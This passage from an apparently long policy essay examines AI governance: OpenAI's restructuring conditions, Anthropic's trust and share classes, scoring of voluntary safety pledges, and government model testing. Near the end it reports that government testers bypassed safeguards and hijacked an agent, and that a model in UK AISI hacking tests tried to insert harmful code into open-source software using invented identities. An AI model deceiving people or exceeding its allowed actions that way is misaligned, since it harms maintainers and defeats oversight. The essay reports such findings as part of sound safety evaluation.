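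OpenAI's nonprofit status gave outsiders more leverage, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, urged both to block the conversion. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation after all. Jennings's office says the change followed prompting from her and Bonta.

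In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised plan, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary public benefit law only asks directors to balance the two.
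- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the corporation's board meetings and see what its directors see, but cannot be one of them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lets the state check compliance. Senior people at the corporation must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. It must also pay for any experts the state hires to review the proposal. A San Francisco court would hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These duties bind OpenAI, unlike the pledges it made at the White House and in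 Seoul. The two officials secured the duties under charity law, without any statute on AI.

According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Hedley had wanted the officials to block the restructuring but saw "silver linings" in the duty to consider only the mission and in the committee's power to halt releases. The foundation also made a large financial concession when OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. It had been entitled to everything above the cap, and it kept a 26% stake in the corporation.

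The value of the foundation's control depends on who exercises it, and many foundation directors also sit on the corporation's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is much better than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two foundation directors not sit on the corporation's board. Kolter is one such director. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only a nonvoting observer on the corporation's board.

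Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but the decision stands unless the committee acts, with the launch approaching and the rest of the company probably in favour. The foundation can also surrender the special shares that give it control. It would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general could not veto the surrender but would have time to go to court.

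The critic Robert Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board's attempt to remove Altman does not clearly contradict him, because it failed and, if the later review is right, the board acted because it had lost trust in the chief executive rather than to impose the nonprofit's values. However, Weissman's argument is about the past, and the duty to consider only the mission is new.

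Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued over the company's turn towards profit. A three-week trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). The conditions of October 2025 remain the main legal constraint on OpenAI's structure.

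### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. In 2023 it created a special class of stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The stock pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove directors. The trust began with one of five board seats, and its share grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now fills four of seven seats.

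Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, though choosing directors may require good judgement of people more than technical knowledge.

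The trust cannot itself forbid a release. According to Anthropic's filing for its share listing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a dangerous launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would stop it. Even the board's role in releases is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on such decisions.

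The trust also lost its board majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted management unless another director joined them. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, which suggests that they did not expect a close vote.

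It is less clear who could abolish or weaken the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued from Anthropic's statements that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or end the arrangement. Loops found no such power in the charter, which allows the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, and inferred that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in early October. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Outsiders could not judge the safeguard without knowing these terms, because a trust that stockholders could dissolve would restrain them only while they tolerated it.

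### What Anthropic's share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides votes and profits among five classes of stock. This largely rules out the usual worry about a listing, that public shareholders will vote out directors who put anything ahead of profit.

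| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, as well as the founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
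| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders have gained more from this arrangement than the trust has. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. The founders' single share now decides all three seats, and Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting that share's power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share follows the public shareholders' vote if a majority of the founders cannot agree. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow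 any attempt to take it over.

Employees can also have a formal say over one of the trust's four directors, who holds a "designated" seat. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust's other three seats are not a majority of the seven-seat board, so in a serious conflict its control could depend on the staff. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

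Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can choose most of its directors.

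The employee vote could protect against trustees who turn out to be foolish or captured by an outside interest. Anthropic's staff may also care more about safety than most shareholders do. But OpenAI's employees, who had no such vote, defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to resign, and Anthropic employees who own shares could lose money if the trust blocked a profitable product.

Anthropic's stock structure can protect its directors from shareholders' votes, but it does not remove the company's need for money or the pressure to compete. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, so it will have to keep growing or raise more money. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Lichtenberg reports that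 each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. These would be worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which considerably weakens their personal motive but does not reduce the company's need for revenue.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Dario Amodei's fears about AI are sincere but argues that they come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". This is a fair point about priorities, though a company that believes less careful rivals will build the same systems anyway could raise money through a listing for reasons of safety as well as profit. The founders would act in much the same way under either motive, at least until safety required them to give up something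 large.

### Has a board or trust ever stopped a profitable decision?

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, said in an Associated Press report republished by ABC News that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's safety committee halting a release over management's objection, or of Anthropic's trust removing a director to prevent a release. Both companies have delayed models under their own safety policies, but according to public accounts, executives and staff made those decisions. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, most recently when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan now serves on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, whom the trust also chose. These appointments are evidence that the trust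 works as an appointing body, but they are little evidence of how its directors would act in a dispute.

The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence against these structures. Executives may drop a plan because they expect the board to reject it, and a director who wins an argument in private has little reason to announce it. Aprill notes that companies have to disclose little about their governance, so outsiders might not be able to tell a structure that worked quietly from one that did nothing. The trust's majority and the OpenAI committee's current legal status are also recent. But the companies are asking the public to rely on these bodies now, without having published an example that would justify it.

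State attorneys general Jennings and Bonta defeated OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, the clearest case of anyone stopping a major commercial plan at either company. OpenAI's structure still mattered, since they could act only because a charity controlled the business. They probably have no comparable power over Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

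## The White House and Seoul pledges and how far companies kept them

Public pledges leave more evidence than boards and trusts do, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it later published. Researchers have done this for the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024.

### The White House commitments, scored

The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not undo the pledges. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to sixteen.

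Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. This gave 480 scores. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

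| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models for dangerous behaviour, using their own staff and independent experts | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights against theft and insiders | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
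| Watermarking | Let people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, advance privacy and protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education about AI | 3 | 35% |

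The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would have a commercial reason to do anyway, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

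Model weight security had the lowest average score. In their summary, Wang and colleagues put it at 17%, with eleven companies, including Palantir, at zero. But in their detailed results Palantir gets all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

Anthropic's score on this commitment shows how the method worked. There were three indicators, each worth one point. Anthropic earned the first point, for storing and handling its weights in a secure environment, because it had described measures to protect them, including controls that require two people to approve an action. It earned the second, for having a programme to detect insider threats, because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. It did not earn the third, for limiting access to the weights to staff who needed them for their work,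 because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights all along, but it lost the point because it had not published a clear enough statement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and doesn't establish that a company broke its promise.

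The scoring can also err in a company's favor. OpenAI earned the third point, which Anthropic missed, because it had described an internal system for controlling access to sensitive resources, including model weights. OpenAI may by then have fixed the weak access controls that William Saunders described to the Senate, but if it had not, the scoring could not have detected the weakness, because the only admissible evidence came from OpenAI.

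Watermarking also inflates the results, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points automatically. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84% on watermarking, and six of them helped to steer an industry body that sets a common technical standard for labelling content. That shared standard may have made the watermarking promise easier to keep than the promise to "empower" a safety team, for which only Google and Inflection earned the point.

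### Whether the pledge changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the later signing date probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that suited the commitments, in which case the White House pledges partly described existing practice.

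The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The pledge could explain this gap, since its signatories promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and four of them founded this one in the same month. The gap could also reflect the members' size, since large companies have more staff to write safety documents. Researchers would need similar scores from before July 2023 to separate these explanations.

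Sharing non-public information with government is a more promising example. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The two companies had made their promise in July 2023, before the institute existed. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of the other fourteen companies that made the same promise had kept it.

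Some companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Both readings suited the companies, though the promises were worded loosely enough to allow them.

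For this reason, the first of the paper's three recommendations is that governments make commitments precise, by specifying the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. "Protecting children", for example, is so imprecise that Meta earned the point for working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

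The second recommendation is to fit commitments to the companies that make them. The White House asked essentially the same of every company, so some that hardly developed models promised to protect model weights. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so, read literally, it required little of a company that stayed behind its rivals. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

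Third, Wang and colleagues want commitments that the public can verify, for example by having each company publish a standard report, six months after signing, on what it did to keep each promise. They accept that publishing every security measure could help thieves. However, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. A standard report would make gaps easier to see, but confirming that it was true would take an auditor or a government tester with access to the company.

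### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK and South Korean governments also specified much of the framework's content. A company had to explain how it chose its danger thresholds, give examples of intolerable risk, describe what it would do if a model crossed a threshold, and say what part, if any, outsiders played in judging its compliance. The company could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

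The governments named no body to check the results. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Nonprofits did the checking. One of them, the Midas Project (2025), concluded nine days after the 10 February deadline that most of the sixteen companies had failed to meet every part of the pledge, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

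METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, contains twelve frameworks. Ten came from the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was only a draft. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined after Seoul. Of the six remaining original signatories, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu had published nothing.

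In August 2024 METR compared the safety frameworks of three companies, and by March 2025 it could compare twelve. This increase is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores. Some companies might have written a framework anyway because regulation was approaching in Europe, but a public deadline probably hurried them. The number stopped rising after the deadline passed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, still covers twelve companies, although four more had by then joined the original sixteen signatories.

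The companies had also promised more than to publish a framework. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, eight of them from original signatories. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the pledge. The promise to stop in extreme cases was more demanding, and only six of the sixteen original signatories had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 all of these except G42 and Microsoft had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

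*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter test of quality, scoring the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for managing risk. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with only about a third of the available marks. Many of the criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low mark is stronger evidence of a weak framework than of a broken pledge.

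### Late, silent and disputed cases

xAI met the February deadline only with a draft, which it promised to revise within three months. That date passed in May 2025 with no acknowledgement on the company's official channels. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline. The delay mattered because xAI was releasing models in the meantime, and it is hard to hold a company to thresholds that it still describes as provisional. The finished version did not satisfy the Future of Life Institute's reviewers either. They found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

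Google had published its framework well before the deadline. The dispute was over one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in late March 2025. It published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that the documentation would come with the full release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI.

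Both sides had a case. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so, with no exception for experimental releases. But the text sets no date by which a company must report on each model, so Google could have finished every test before release and still left the public unable to know that for three weeks. The text also doesn't stop a company from choosing when its reporting duty begins by deciding when a release is no longer experimental.

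Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral had still not published frameworks by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Chinese law partly explains Zhipu's delay. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that, since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. American companies faced no such legal check in 2024, but the Chinese check mostly concerns content and ordinary security and does little about catastrophic risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess and red-team their models, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025.

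### Outside ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, on subjects including testing, present harms and whistleblower protection. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. They judged the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, and averaged them within each area and then across the areas.

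| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Published |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F | Published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Did not sign |
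| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Signed, not published |

Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, the highest overall grade any company received. The industry was weakest on "existential safety", which refers to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. xAI scored lower overall than Z.ai, even though xAI had published the framework that Z.ai promised but never produced. One reason was xAI's failing grade for present harms, which followed reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Publishing a framework, the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check, was therefore a poor guide to how the experts judged a company overall.

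These grades depend more on judgement than the White House scores do. The judges included Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 open letter, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so they were not a random sample of opinion. One indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and another was whether it had answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. A company that disagreed with the institute's outlook could therefore lose credit without being any less careful. Still, Wang and colleagues used a much more mechanical method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. Both rankings may partly reward companies for what they say publicly, since the institute also relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official company reports were true.

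The reviewers found that no company had run controlled experiments on whether its current flagship model made people more able to cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. A government institute with its own staff and budget could at least test models without depending on the developer for income.

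## Voluntary testing by government institutes in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have government institutes that test frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI is a research body within the British government. Their work is the best evidence available for the claim that voluntary arrangements build skills and habits that later laws can rely on.

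### How a testing agreement works

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

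The company chooses which version of a model to supply, and this affects what testers can learn. The version that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need one that refuses less to find out what the model could do for an attacker. To test how easily an attacker could get round the refusals, they need the safeguards switched on. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic has supplied models at several stages of development, along with internal security information.

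The institute's staff ask the model questions, give it tasks to carry out with software tools, have scientists examine its answers, and try to trick it into answering malicious requests. They report their findings to the company. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the results also reach officials who work on national security. The public sometimes gets a summary.

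Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or postpone a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" and relies on their goodwill. Some developers had not given UK AISI early access to their models by the spring of 2024, and a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

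### The joint tests of late 2024

On 19 November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been released four weeks earlier. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how each institute separately tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models.

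The hacking results show how immature this kind of measurement was. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, Sonnet solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the British institute's beginner-level tasks, Sonnet led, 36% to 29%. An official who saw only one set of results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better at hacking. More likely, neither set could support a conclusion, since the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

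The biology tests raised a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, Sonnet mostly did far worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it specialist software, it sometimes did better than the experts. The measured danger of a model therefore depends partly on how much effort testers put into helping it, and a company in a hurry may put in little. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

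Both institutes could routinely get round the safeguards they tested, and reported their findings to Anthropic before the release. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic released the model on schedule. That was not necessarily reckless, because other companies' systems had the same weakness, the institutes said that safeguard tests alone could not determine a model's risks, and the model's abilities were modest by later standards. But even if the findings had been alarming, the institutes could have done no more than test the model and report the results.

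They also called the results preliminary, because they had worked in "a limited time period with finite resources". NIST does not say how many days they had. Brief access is still useful because finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence however short the test, but failing to find one in a few days is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The practical response has been to test more often. The agreements allow work after release, and Anthropic shares models during development, which gives testers more time than the last days before a launch. Companies have since discussed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who would have even more time.

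A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers the same three kinds of ability but lists no assessment of safeguards. The agreements allowed this variation because no rule specified what a test had to include.

### New names and fixed flaws

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on what the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), called "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The US institute became CAISI that June, with new instructions to serve as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it must also help protect American companies from security threats, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure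 AI Innovation*.

An agency that both helps companies and judges them may become reluctant to embarrass the companies it depends on. But so far, the help has produced the clearest successes of voluntary testing. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and found two flaws, partly by using the product itself. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's researchers combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

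Anthropic had both institutes attack successive versions of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The testers found several ways to bypass them, including disguised requests and "universal jailbreaks", which get past many different refusals. Anthropic changed the system's design in response, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

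These cases are good evidence that government testers are skilled, but weaker evidence that voluntary testing can restrain a company. In the ChatGPT Agent case, officials proved OpenAI's engineers wrong about their own product. However, the accounts come largely from the companies, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to quickly fix an agent that could be hijacked. A better test would be a flaw that a company could fix only by delaying a launch for months, but no such case is public.

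### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements to fit its new instructions. The new terms provide for testing before and after release, and for work in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that they could not bring to a company's office. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since August 2024, including some on unreleased models. It probably could not have gained this experience if it had waited for Congress to pass a law.

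NIST's announcement gives no results from the 40 evaluations. There are fair reasons to keep some of them secret. A detailed account of how a model helps with biology could help someone make a weapon, and companies would share fewer early models if they expected every weakness found in them to become public. The company and the government, which are best placed to act on the results, can still see them. But no one else can tell whether the institute found serious problems, whether the company fixed them, or whether the tests were any good. Publishing a list of the models tested, the subjects covered and the number of serious findings still open would reveal little to an attacker.

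With these agreements, five of the leading American developers had agreed to government testing, which is the practice for which the argument about norms is strongest. Wildeford writes that a voluntary practice must be common and approved by experts to count as reasonable care in court, but it need not be universal. If a model contributes to a disaster, a developer that had skipped government testing might therefore have to explain to a court why it did less than its rivals. No court has yet decided such a case. The following month, an executive order set up a federal testing framework that was still formally voluntary.

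Britain's published funding figures cover more than UK AISI. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) doesn't specify how much of this will go to testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical specialists despite paying less than companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several of them use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators.

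The AI Security Institute can also study open-weight models without the developer's permission, because the weights are published and anyone with enough computing power can run them. It found that two recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough idea of how long the safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from becoming widely available.

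### How Britain lost and regained access

By the summer of 2026, testing itself had become risky. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the models, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into software that outside volunteers maintain, and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. The person refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber tests. OpenAI also disclosed an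 incident during UK AISI's tests of its models that July, which the institute contained about an hour after detecting it.

The institute had uncovered behaviour that the company and governments needed to know about, but its precautions had failed to confine that behaviour to the test. A law requiring tests would not have prevented this. Testers need to learn how to contain such models before testing becomes compulsory and more frequent.

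Weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). British officials feared that only the United States would review frontier AI (Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British until American agencies had examined them. A senior US official said "they're American companies" and described the request as policy for every new frontier model (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

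The first reports treated the Mythos 5.1 refusal as Anthropic's decision, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that an order from the White House prompted it. The official's description of a standing policy makes Butcher's version fairly plausible, although UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organisations. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had restored access after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the news about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least a month.

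Access can depend on the company's home government as well as on the company's discretion, which the original objection overlooked. Defenders can reply that the arrangement recovered quickly because all sides found it useful. They can also point out that a British law might not have helped. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had no British sales of it to lose. A legal duty would have had more force for Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but it would have forced Anthropic to choose between the instructions of two governments. Under a statute, Britain would at least have been asserting a right instead of asking for a favour.

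### Whether testing has led to law

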